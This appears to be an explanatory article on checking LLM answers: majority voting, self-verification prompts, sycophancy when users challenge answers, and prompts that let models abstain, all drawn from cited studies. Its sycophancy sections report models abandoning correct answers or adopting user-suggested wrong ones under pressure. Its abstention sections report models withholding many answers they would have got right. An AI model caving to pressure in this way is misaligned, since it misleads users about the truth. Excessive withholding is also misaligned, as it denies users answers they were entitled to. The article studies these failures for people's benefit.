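| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

The first three tests are competition mathematics with numerical answers, and the other two are multiple-choice. The index rose in all ten comparisons. Several of the individual differences could be due to chance, so the consistent direction is more convincing than any single figure. However, all ten comparisons come from two sizes of one model.

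A model that reasons makes fewer errors, so the two modes were wrong on different sets of questions. To allow for this, Althoubi looked only at questions that both modes got wrong at least twice. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough questions. This may be because reasoning removes careless slips, which vary, and leaves misunderstandings, which repeat, but Althoubi did not test this explanation.

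### Why reasoning does not make voting useless

Voting should help less if wrong answers coincide more often, but the MATH-500 results don't clearly show this. Going from one sample to eight raised accuracy by an average of 3.5 points for the four models without reasoning and 1.1 points for the four with it. However, the reasoning models had less room to improve, because they already got about 95–96% right on a single try. Both groups closed about a quarter of the gap to 100% (0.249 without reasoning and 0.250 with it).

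Althoubi explains this by two effects that roughly cancel. On a question where most samples are wrong, the right answer can win only if the wrong answers are scattered, and reasoning makes them less scattered. But reasoning also makes such questions rarer. Averaged over the ten comparisons, most samples were wrong on 36.9% of questions with reasoning off and on 13.6% with it on. On most of the remaining questions, the right answer has enough votes to win however the errors are distributed.

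The evidence for the second effect is much stronger, because these difficult questions became rarer in all ten comparisons. On questions where a minority of samples were right, voting found the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others, but that difference could be due to chance. On the other four tests combined, reasoning models gained 16% of the available improvement and the others gained 9%, so the near-perfect balance on MATH-500 does not hold generally.

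Althoubi also tried giving more weight to votes that seemed more reliable, using signals such as the length of the reasoning and the probability of the answer. None of the 280 combinations of weighting method, model and test did significantly better than a plain vote. Weighting changed the winner in only 1.5% of cases, and the new winner was right in 56.3% of those. For Qwen3-8B, a high probability on the answer itself was a sign of a right answer with reasoning off, but of a wrong one with reasoning on.

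On MATH-500, one reasoned answer from Qwen3-8B was more accurate than a vote over eight answers without reasoning, and it used fewer tokens. The reasoned answer was right 94.8% of the time and used about 5,250 tokens per question, while the vote was right 89.4% of the time and used about 9,600. Voting over eight reasoned answers raised accuracy to 96.4% but used roughly eight times as many tokens as a single reasoned answer.

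### High agreement on wrong answers

Strong agreement among samples does not prove that an answer is right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, examined 265,000 samples collected by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course, who wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

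The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement less often, in 62% of cases on the same questions, and was wrong in 36% of those cases. The larger model was more consistent overall but about equally accurate. In a separate comparison, asking GPT-4.1 mini for a chain of thought lowered the share of high-agreement answers that were wrong from 39% to 28%.

These models are old, and Ding notes that a few of the questions may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct. A small test of newer models had similar results. On 88% of 48 questions, at least 80% of Claude Opus 4.7's samples gave the same answer, and that answer was wrong on 36% of those questions. Its majority answer was right on only 58% of all the questions, though leading models score near the maximum on this test under normal conditions. The setup probably lowered its accuracy, so its error rate in ordinary use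 is likely to be much lower.

Some of the agreement between repeated answers comes from the order of the options. Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions and asked them again. The accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer fell from 50% to 29%, and GPT-4.1's fell from 46% to 39%. With so few questions, these drops could be partly due to chance. GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer had the same content in every order on only 35% of the questions, and both models chose option D too rarely, regardless of its content. It therefore helps to shuffle the options each time a multiple-choice question is repeated, so that a preference for one position can't produce the agreement.

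Samples can agree on a wrong answer without influencing each other. Zhang and colleagues worked out how often a model gave each wrong answer to a question, then simulated independent draws with those frequencies. For five open models, the simulation reproduced nearly all the agreement in votes that chose a wrong answer. Each model had a most common wrong answer to a given question, and drawing more samples made that answer more certain to win the vote. For GPT-4.1, the simulation reproduced 81–93% of the agreement on GPQA Diamond but only 59–78% on AIME, perhaps because the participants had used different prompts.

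### Voting across different models

Asking several models doesn't necessarily solve this, even though their training differs. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without web access on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer scored 0.843, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905 alone. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2 also beat the vote. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

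Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help because the models make the same mistakes, but that is only part of the explanation. The vote also gave the weakest model, which scored 0.577, as much weight as the strongest. The 15 models had an average score of about 0.75, so the vote did almost ten points better than a randomly picked model would on average. Voting is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which model is best, but using the best model alone is better if it is known.

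At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which Manrique and colleagues take as a sign that the group collectively "knows" the answers. But if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. We can therefore infer little from the figure about how much a better voting rule could improve accuracy.

How often two models share an error depends on the test. Ding found 14 questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong, and on ten of them they chose the same wrong option, about twice as often as chance would predict. In *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3.1-70B repeated only 9.6% of the errors that Qwen2.5-14B made in every sample. That paper used open-ended questions, which allow far more wrong answers than the three options in Ding's test. Its percentage also includes questions that Llama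 got right, while Ding counted only questions that both models missed. A second model is therefore more useful for checking an open-ended answer than Ding's results suggest, though its agreement doesn't prove the answer is right.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

OpenAI's researchers asked a chatbot for a colleague's birthday and got three different wrong dates. No vote among them could have produced the right date, but the disagreement showed that at least two were wrong. Several error detectors likewise use disagreement between answers as a sign of error.

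*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) applied repeated sampling to longer texts. OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote 238 short Wikipedia-style biographies, and human annotators found false information in 73% of the sentences. The model then wrote 20 more versions of each biography. In one form of the method, a language model judged whether each version supported each sentence of the original. A sentence that most versions did not support was probably false. The method detected false sentences better than the probabilities GPT-3 had assigned to its own words, and it needs only the text of the answers. However, it takes a lot of computation, since checking a biography of eight sentences requires 20 more biographies and 160 judgments.

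Simple matching treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, avoid this by grouping answers by meaning. They draw ten answers to a question and ask a language model whether each of two answers implies the other. If both do, the answers go into the same group. In the simplest version, they then calculate

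H = −Σ p_c ln(p_c),

where *p_c* is the share of answers in group *c*. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, a six-to-four split gives 0.67, and ten different meanings give 2.30. One of their examples asks for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. A model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D, so the score would be high.

The researchers scored each detector by how often it rated a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 50%. Semantic entropy averaged 79% across 30 combinations of tasks and older open models, compared with 69% for a measure based on exact wording. Grouping can also cause false alarms. For example, the method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as disagreeing answers about the launch date of a television service.

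Farquhar and colleagues say their method can't catch errors that a model makes consistently. Tan and colleagues studied those errors. For each wrong answer, they drew 15 more samples and called the error self-consistent if all of them meant the same thing. With Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, semantic entropy scored 88% on other errors but only 46% on self-consistent ones, slightly worse than a coin toss. The low score follows almost directly from the definition, since answers that all agree have the lowest possible entropy.

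More surprisingly, the score of a classifier trained on the model's internal activity also fell, from 92% to 79%. Adding the internal activity of a second model raised it to 87%, but chat users have no access to that information. In tests of Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. If this continues in newer models, any check based on disagreement will miss a growing share of their errors.

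Agreement is still informative on some tasks. In Althoubi's tests, the same kind of comparison scored 95% for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 with reasoning off and 92% with it on, but only about 74% on GPQA Diamond in both modes. Multiple-choice questions limit any such detector, because a lucky guess looks the same as any other correct answer.

### What it costs and whether a chat user can do it

Each sample is a full answer, so ten samples use about ten times the computation of one. A program can request them at the same time, which keeps the wait short but doesn't reduce the computation. Wang and colleagues found that five or ten samples gave most of the improvement. Stopping as soon as one answer has a clear lead saves more computation. In Ding's simulations, stopping early used an average of 20 samples instead of 50 without increasing the error rate.

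A chat user can ask a question several times and count the answers by hand if they are short. The user has to ask in a new chat each time, with any memory of past conversations switched off, because earlier answers in the same chat become part of the prompt and can influence the next one. Asking for "five independent answers" in a single message has the same problem, because the model writes each answer after the previous ones.

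Two fresh chats are enough for a rough check, and if the answers differ, at least one is wrong. But looking up a date, a quotation or a drug dose in a reliable source is often faster than opening five chats, and it can also correct an error that the model would repeat in all five.

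## Asking the model to check its own answer

A verification prompt asks a model to check or revise an answer it has already given. Users can type one, such as "check your work" or "are you sure?", and developers can build one into software to run after every answer. Checking can correct a wrong answer, but it can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Which happens more often depends on how the check works and how many of the first answers were wrong.

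### Chain-of-Verification

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, split self-checking into four steps. One model carries out all four without a search engine. Their main example is a request to name politicians born in New York City, which ChatGPT answered incorrectly.

1. The model drafts an answer. The draft lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg, among others.
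2. It reads the question and the draft, and writes new questions that test the draft's claims, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. It answers those questions, giving Chicago for Clinton, Queens (a part of New York City) for Trump and Boston for Bloomberg.
4. It writes a final answer that takes these results into account. The new list keeps Trump, drops Clinton and Bloomberg, and adds Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

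A model can put Clinton on the list and then correctly say she was born in Chicago. A request for New York politicians probably tends to bring up famous names linked with the city, while a question about one person's birthplace leads more directly to the stored fact. In the experiments, only about 17% of the entries on the model's lists were right, but it answered about 70% of the checking questions correctly. The method can therefore help when the model has stored a fact but failed to use it, though not when it never learned the fact.

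The model should not see the draft during the third step, because a draft that lists Clinton among people born in New York makes the model more likely to answer "New York" when asked where she was born. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested this on lists of people with a given profession born in a given city. When the model could see the draft while writing and answering the checking questions, 29% of the entries on its final lists were right. When it answered the questions without the draft, 32% were right if it took them one at a time and 36% if it took them all together.

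On a harder set of lists, precision was about three points lower when the questions were yes-or-no ("Was she born in New York?") than when they were open ("Where was she born?"). In some examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever a yes-or-no question stated, whether or not it was true.

### How many right items the method lost

The tests used Llama 65B, an open model from Meta, and compared Chain-of-Verification with an ordinary prompt with a few worked examples. This table shows the average number of right and wrong items per answer. The figures for biographies are estimates, calculated from the average number of facts and the share that passed an automated fact-check.

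| Task | Right, before | Right, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier lists (profession and birthplace) | 0.59 | 0.38 | 2.95 | 0.79 |
| Harder lists (Wikipedia categories) | 0.55 | 0.52 | 4.05 | 1.52 |
| Biographies | 9.3 | 8.8 | 7.3 | 3.5 |

Over all 56 of the easier questions, that means about 33 right entries and 165 wrong ones before checking, and 21 right and 44 wrong after it, so about two-thirds of the remaining entries were still wrong. Checking also removed more than a third of the right entries, a loss that Dhuliawala and colleagues describe as relatively small. The shorter lists are still much better for someone who has to look up every entry, but worse for someone who wants as many correct names as possible. The harder lists lost hardly any right entries.

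On 418 questions that each needed several short answers, such as who invented the printing press and in what year, the method raised the share of the model's answers that were right from 40% to 50%. It also raised the share of the expected answers that the model found from 38% to 46%.

For biographies, the best version added a step in which the model compared each checking answer with the matching claim in the draft. That version raised the share of facts that passed the fact-check from 55.9% to 71.4%. Without the comparison step, the share rose to 63.7%.

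Llama 65B dates from early 2023. A current reasoning model can run through similar checks in its chain of thought before it answers, so the method probably helps it less. Anyone can still try the method by hand, turning each important claim into an open question and asking it in a new chat.

### A plain request to review the answer

Most people use a simpler check and ask the model to look over its answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this in three steps. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and then answered again with access to the review. The tests included math word problems from GSM8K and everyday-knowledge questions from CommonsenseQA.

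| Model | Test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama-2-70B | GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | CommonsenseQA | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that these models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct. On CommonsenseQA, the wrong options often look somewhat relevant, so asking the model to find problems with its answer may push it toward a wrong option.

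Huang and colleagues found that some of the large gains earlier papers had reported from self-correction depended on access to the right answers. A program compared each answer with the answer key and stopped the process as soon as they matched, so the model couldn't change a right answer to a wrong one. With this help, which isn't available when the answers are unknown, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7%.

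Another reported gain came from a weak first prompt. On a writing task with set requirements, the review prompt described the requirements more fully than the original prompt had. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 without review and 75.1 after it. If a user knows what a reviewer should look for, it is better to include that in the first prompt.

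*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) disputes the general conclusion, reporting that self-correction works if the review prompt is neutral and the model always picks its most likely next word. Huang and colleagues had already tried that combination with GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, and both models' scores still fell. But GPT-4-Turbo's drop was sometimes only half a percentage point, or one question out of 200. The evidence that self-correction lowers scores is strong for Llama-2 and for GPT-3.5 on CommonsenseQA, but much weaker for GPT-4-Turbo.

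### Counting rescued and spoiled answers

An overall score doesn't show how many answers changed in each direction. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) count changes from wrong to right, which they call rescues, separately from changes from right to wrong, which they call regressions. The change in accuracy is the number of rescues minus the number of regressions, divided by the number of questions. Replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't affect accuracy.

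To decide whether a check is worth using, it helps to relate these counts to the first answers. Let *w* be the share of first answers that are wrong, *r* the share of those wrong answers that the check rescues, and *s* the share of the right answers that it spoils. Then

change in accuracy = w × r − (1 − w) × s.

The check improves accuracy only if

w × r > (1 − w) × s.

For a model that is 90% right, *w* is 0.1, so the check improves accuracy only if 0.1 × *r* > 0.9 × *s*. It has to rescue wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it spoils right ones. Suppose it rescues 30% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones. Out of 1,000 questions, it rescues 30 of the 100 wrong answers but spoils 45 of the 900 right ones, and accuracy falls to 88.5%.

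| Accuracy before the check | Rescued per 1,000 | Spoiled per 1,000 | Accuracy after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 120 | 30 | 69.0% |
| 80% | 60 | 40 | 82.0% |
| 90% | 30 | 45 | 88.5% |
| 98% | 6 | 49 | 93.7% |

At these rates, the check stops helping once the model is about 86% accurate. A verification prompt that improved an older model's answers can therefore make a more accurate model's answers worse, even if it still catches the same share of errors.

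### What happens after "Are you sure?"

Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, challenged ten models on their answers to seven classification tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 17 points across five challenges, including one from a user who claimed to have a PhD. The question "Are you sure?" alone lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 22.9.

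When asked "Are you sure?", the models changed 36.4% of their wrong answers and 24.8% of their right ones, which suggests some ability to detect their own errors. Their accuracy still fell, because they had started with more right answers than wrong ones and a changed wrong answer could still be wrong. GPT-4's accuracy fell less than most, by an average of 6.4 points across the five challenges.

The same arithmetic applies to newer models. *CausalT5k* (2026) includes 304 cases that test reasoning about cause and effect, and measures how models respond to pressure, which it describes as the assertion of a conflicting belief. This is harsher than a neutral question. GPT-5.2 was right 87.8% of the time at first. Under pressure, it corrected 64.9% of its wrong answers and gave up only 12.7% of its right ones, yet its accuracy fell to 84.5%. The first rate was about five times the second, but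 because the model started with about seven right answers for every wrong one, the ratio had to exceed seven for accuracy to rise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up 75.2% of its right answers and fell from 96.7% to 27.3%. The much older GPT-3.5 rose from 61.8% to 87.2%, partly because it had so many errors to correct.

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated the user's doubt from any answer the user suggests. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, first answered 200 trivia questions and got 119 right. Tran then continued from those same answers in several ways:

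| User's next message | Wrong answers rescued | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral request to answer again | 0 | 5 |
| "I think that's wrong" | 12 | 71 |
| States the right answer, without objecting | 57 | 10 |
| States a plausible wrong answer, without objecting | 1 | 77 |

Accuracy fell from 59.5% to 30% when the user objected without suggesting another answer. When the user did suggest one, the model usually adopted it, whether it was right or wrong. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found the same tendency in three small models. Naming an answer in the objection raised the share of replies that matched it by 14 to 50 percentage points. If a user asks "Isn't it 1998?" and the model agrees, its agreement is poor evidence that 1998 is correct.

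Leading models differ widely in how they react to being challenged. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven of them, mostly with reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum. Six also did an arithmetic task with known right answers, in which the model had to track two counters through repeated steps. Under four of the six polite challenges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed calculations in 70–91% of its replies, up from 15% without a challenge, and 85–94% of the replies with calculations ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 often switched answers without recalculating, and when the user stated the opposite view fairly confidently, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones.

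The same study included moral questions, with no answer counted as correct. On these questions, the models that gave way to a user's opinion were mostly not the ones that gave way to a simple objection. GPT-5 mini's verdicts shifted by 38 points under a fairly confident opinion but by only 5 under a mild objection. Testing a model with one kind of challenge is therefore a poor guide to how it will respond to another.

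*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that efforts to stop a model from giving up a right answer when the user offers no new information can also make it worse at correcting a wrong one when the user supplies evidence. For arithmetic, the results for Sonnet 4.6 suggest asking for a fresh calculation with visible steps instead of expressing doubt, though Huang and Zhang did not compare those two prompts.

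### When checking is easier than solving

Self-review works much better on some questions for language models, those whose answers are easier to check than to find. A crossword answer, for example, can take minutes to find and seconds to check against the squares.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five newer models answer, review and revise without outside help. In one task, SAT, the model gets a logical formula and must find a combination of true and false values that satisfies it. Finding one can be very hard, but checking one only requires putting the values into the formula. BBEH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and HLE consists of expert-level academic questions. The table gives rescued and spoiled answers as shares of all questions.

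| Model | Task | Before | Rescued | Spoiled | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | SAT | 75.6% | 17.9% | 0.0% | 93.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | SAT | 97.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | BBEH, open answers | 80.9% | 1.8% | 0.4% | 82.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | BBEH, multiple-choice | 35.0% | 12.8% | 13.3% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | HLE, multiple-choice | 34.2% | 10.6% | 9.3% | 35.4% |
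| Claude Haiku 4.5 | HLE, multiple-choice | 11.0% | 11.0% | 8.5% | 13.5% |

On SAT, reviewing removed about two-thirds of the errors on average across the five models, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. Within BBEH, reviewing also tended to help more on tasks whose answers are easier to verify.

The small gain in the last row is misleading. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 11% right at first, then changed more than three-quarters of those right answers (8.5 percentage points) to wrong ones. Its score still rose because nearly nine-tenths of its first answers were wrong, and some of the replacements happened to be right. The model may have been guessing again, and the gain could be due to chance.

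These results are more favorable to self-review than those of Huang and colleagues, and the models are much newer. But Stav and colleagues did not test whether using the extra calls for a majority vote would have helped more. Huang and colleagues made a similar comparison with GPT-3.5 on GSM8K. Three copies of the model that criticized one another's answers reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses, while a majority vote over nine responses reached 88.2%.

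### Correcting others' errors but not its own

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the knowledge to notice it, or because it has the knowledge and doesn't apply it. To separate these causes, *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gave models the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message stated that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the error appeared as the model's own answer, which the model could continue. A model that corrected the user but not itself had the knowledge and didn't apply it.

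Tsui measured the gap as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error of its own ÷ accuracy after the user's error).

A model that recovered from 80% of the user's errors and 28% of the same errors in its own answer would have a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 open non-reasoning models was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error and letting the model continue reduced the gap by 89.3% on average. Tsui traces the problem to training examples, which mostly show polished answers without corrections. In several common collections, the typical example contained no words such as "Wait" or "However", while in two collections written by reasoning models it contained 30 to 170 of them. This explanation fits the finding that reasoning models had little or no blind spot. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*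 (2025) found that ordinary models can still recover from errors planted in their reasoning.

Pasting an answer into a new chat and presenting it as someone else's removes the blind spot, but in most cases the model still can't find the mistake. When models saw errors that they had really made, presented as the user's, they corrected only 4.3–10.8% of them. Tsui's other results don't show that users should rely on this technique, because Tsui planted most of the errors and many were easy to spot.

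### Checks that add information

When a model reviews its own answer, it uses the same parameters that produced the answer. If the model has stored a wrong date, rereading the date will not reveal the error. A calculator, a running program or a document can provide information that the first answer didn't use.

Ma and Zhang compared further reasoning with running code as ways to check answers to 150 competition math problems, using three open reasoning models. Each model first answered each problem 16 times, and the answer chosen by majority vote was right 78.4% of the time. The model then made eight more attempts, either by reasoning again or by writing programs that a computer ran. A new answer replaced the original only if enough of the eight attempts agreed on it.

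| Method | Attempts that had to agree | Rescued per 100 | Spoiled per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 5 of 8 | 2.81 | 0.67 |
| Programs | 6 of 8 | 2.59 | 0 |
| More reasoning | 7 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

With a requirement of five or six, more reasoning changed only a few answers in either direction. It usually confirmed the vote, and when the vote was wrong, the new attempts mostly didn't agree on an answer. Programs did better but corrected only about one in eight wrong votes. The computer can do the calculation correctly, but the model still has to turn the problem into the right program. Ma and Zhang also did not show that running the code caused the improvement, since writing a program may itself lead a model to approach the problem differently.

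A second model can bring different knowledge to a check. In the same experiment, a stronger model corrected up to nine wrong votes per 100 when it checked a weaker one. But when it was much stronger, using it alone was more accurate than using it as a checker.

### Asking for a search or for sources

An instruction like "search the web and cite your sources" adds information only if the model can search. Without a search tool, the model writes references from the same parameters that produced the answer. Asking it whether the references are real has the same weakness. When a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had given him were real, it wrongly confirmed that they were.

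When a model can search, the benefit depends on what the search finds. Tran tested this by giving four open models a source instead of having them search for one. For each question, the models received one sentence, which an ordinary keyword search had picked from documents about that question. Tran used questions that the model had answered wrongly twice and, to see whether the sentence did any harm, others that it had answered correctly twice.

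Given the top-ranked sentence, the models corrected 22–27% of the repeated errors. They corrected 90 of 111 errors when the sentence contained the right answer, but only 20 of 330 when it didn't. A sentence without the answer could also lead the models to change right answers to wrong ones, in the worst case 70% of them. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, and larger ones may be better at ignoring an unhelpful source.

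A finished product that searched for its facts also made errors. Dhuliawala and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison of biographies in which 61.6% of the facts from the search-based service Perplexity passed an automated check, compared with 58.7% for ChatGPT without search. Search helped most with very obscure facts. Both products have changed a lot since then, but a link still doesn't show that the page supports the claim. A user who asks for sources should also ask for the exact passage, then check that it is on the linked page and answers the question.

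### Training a model to check itself

Developers can also build self-checking into a model so that users don't have to ask for it. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do I Really Know?* with a training method called VeriFY. The model learns to answer a question, ask itself a related question, answer that, and then answer the original again. If its two answers to the original question disagree, it abstains. The training examples include wrong answers, so the researchers excluded those answers from the text the model learned to reproduce.

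Altinisik and colleagues report that VeriFY reduced hallucination rates by 9.7–53.3% in models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. Recall, the share of questions a model can answer correctly that it still answers, fell by 0.4–5.7%. Most of the improvement came from abstaining rather than finding the right answer. In one version, the share of trivia questions that Google's Gemma-2-2B got wrong fell from 40.8% to 19.6%, while the share it got right fell from 58.5% to 55.5% and its abstentions rose from 0.7% to 24.9%. On HotpotQA, a harder set of questions that it had not trained on, about 60% of the answers it gave were still wrong.

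## Telling the model it may say "I don't know"

VeriFY reduced wrong answers mainly by teaching models to abstain. Users can request the same behavior without training, usually by prompting the model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure. This can remove most of a model's wrong answers, but it can also make the model withhold answers it would have got right. How many it withholds depends on the model and the rest of the prompt.

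### Making the model guess after it abstains

When a model abstains, the user can't see the answer it would have given, and so can't tell whether it avoided a mistake or withheld something useful. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from Johns Hopkins University, gets around this in two stages. The model first either answers or says "I don't know". If it abstains, it must then give its best guess, which the researchers grade but treat as withheld.

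They can then compare how often the model withholds wrong answers with how often it withholds right ones:

abstention score = share of wrong answers withheld − share of right answers withheld.

A model would score 1 if it withheld every wrong answer and no right ones, and about 0 if it abstained at random, no matter how often.

The main test used 14,267 PopQA questions and three models: OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Meta's Llama 3 8B. GPT-5 mini ran with its reasoning effort set to minimal, so it may have abstained on some questions that it would have answered with more reasoning. The prompt also mentions the second stage from the start, so a model might abstain more readily than in an ordinary chat, where "I don't know" ends the reply.

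### The plain instruction

The simplest prompt told the model to say "I don't know" if it truly didn't know. With it, the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered fell from 97% to 29%, and the error rate among those answers fell from 53% to 22%. The model withheld 88% of its wrong answers, but also 53% of its right ones.

The same words affected the other two models very differently. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70% of the questions, and its error rate fell from 44% to 32%. Llama 3 8B answered only about 0.2% of the questions.

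### A prompt with three more parts

The researchers' own prompt, I-CALM, also lets the model say "I don't know", and adds three things:

- **Stated confidence.** The model gives a number from 0 to 1 with each answer.
- **Announced payoffs.** The prompt promises 1 point for a right answer, 0.4 points for "I don't know" and −1 point for a wrong answer. The points exist only in the text, and nobody uses them to train the model.
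- **Principles.** Five short rules tell the model to be truthful, to show respect and humility, to make no assumptions without evidence, to take responsibility for its words, and to honor reason and clarity.

This table converts the published rates for two of the models into answers per 1,000 questions. The question-only prompt did not ask for guesses.

| Model and prompt | Right, shown | Wrong, shown | Right, withheld | Wrong, withheld |
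|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, question only | 453 | 517 | – | – |
| GPT-5 mini, plain "I don't know" | 226 | 64 | 257 | 453 |
| GPT-5 mini, full prompt | 364 | 200 | 86 | 350 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, question only | 555 | 444 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, plain "I don't know" | 475 | 229 | 93 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, full prompt | 479 | 227 | 66 | 228 |

Zong and colleagues criticize the plain instruction for causing excessive abstention. This is clearly true of Llama but less clear for GPT-5 mini, where the full prompt produced 138 more right answers and 136 more wrong ones than the plain instruction did. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, the plain instruction is the better choice for this model.

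The plain instruction also does better under the full prompt's own point system. Per 1,000 questions, GPT-5 mini would score about 446 points with the plain instruction, 338 with the full prompt, and 400 if it never answered. Answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 70%, and only about 64% of the answers it gave with the full prompt were right.

Gemini showed users nearly the same numbers of right and wrong answers under both prompts, but its abstention score rose from 0.31 to 0.38. The score rose because the guesses Gemini made after abstaining, which users don't see, were right only 22% of the time under the full prompt, compared with 31% under the plain one. The score can therefore improve even when the visible answers don't.

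The full prompt helped Llama most. Llama answered 447 questions per 1,000 instead of two, although 230 of those answers were wrong.

A developer could instead ask the model for a confidence number with each answer and have software hide the answers with the lowest numbers. When the cutoff was set to match the full prompt's coverage, this method had a lower error rate than the prompt for GPT-5 mini (32% against 36%), about the same rate for Gemini and a higher rate for Llama (57% against 52%). Zong and colleagues report that their prompt improves the abstention score by an average of 28.7% over this method. The score fell by 8% for GPT-5 mini and rose by 16% for Gemini and 78% for Llama, so most of the average gain comes from Llama, the weakest model.

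### What each part contributes

To see what each part did, the researchers removed one at a time and tested GPT-5 mini again.

| Prompt | Coverage | Error rate among answers given | Abstention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 56% | 36% | 0.44 |
| Without payoffs | 76% | 43% | 0.33 |
| Without stated confidence | 25% | 26% | 0.30 |
| Without principles | 68% | 42% | 0.38 |

Without the payoffs or the principles, the model answered more questions and got more of them wrong. When it wasn't asked for a confidence number, it abstained on three-quarters of the questions, about as many as with the plain instruction. Perhaps the model abstains less often when it can express doubt with a number instead.

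A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to its chance of being right. Among the answers shown under the full prompt, stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by an average of 15 percentage points for GPT-5 mini, 31 for Gemini and 50 for Llama. In a separate test, GPT-4o mini gave most of its answers a confidence of 0.9 or more, including many wrong ones.

Any one of the five principles produced much of the reduction in wrong answers that all five produced together. GPT-5 mini got 42% of its answers wrong with no principles and 36% with all five. "Do not make assumptions without evidence" alone lowered the rate to 37%. "Treat all topics with respect and humility" alone lowered it to 38%, although it has little to do with evidence, so part of the effect may come from a generally cautious tone.

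### Payoffs work, but not as arithmetic

Telling GPT-5 mini how its answers would be scored changed how often it abstained, but the size of the penalty made little difference. In a version without the principles, 41.8% of its answers were wrong when the penalty for a wrong answer was 1 point, and 42.5% when it was 100 points. With the larger penalty, a model trying to maximize its score would answer only when it was more than 99% sure.

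A very large reward for abstaining had more effect. When "I don't know" earned 40 points and a right answer earned 1, the error rate fell to 28.5%, but the model also withheld about a third of its right answers. It still answered some questions, even though abstaining on all of them would have earned far more points.

The size of the payoffs had no consistent effect. With the principles included, the error rate stayed between 36% and 38% whether the reward for abstaining was 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 points. Multiplying all the payoffs by 10, 100 or 1,000 also changed little. GPT-5 mini seems to respond to being told that abstaining earns something, without calculating when an answer is worth the risk.

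### The model knows no more than before

The full prompt mostly changes which answers a user sees. GPT-5 mini was wrong on 55.0% of the questions with the principles and 55.5% without them, counting its guesses as well as its answers.

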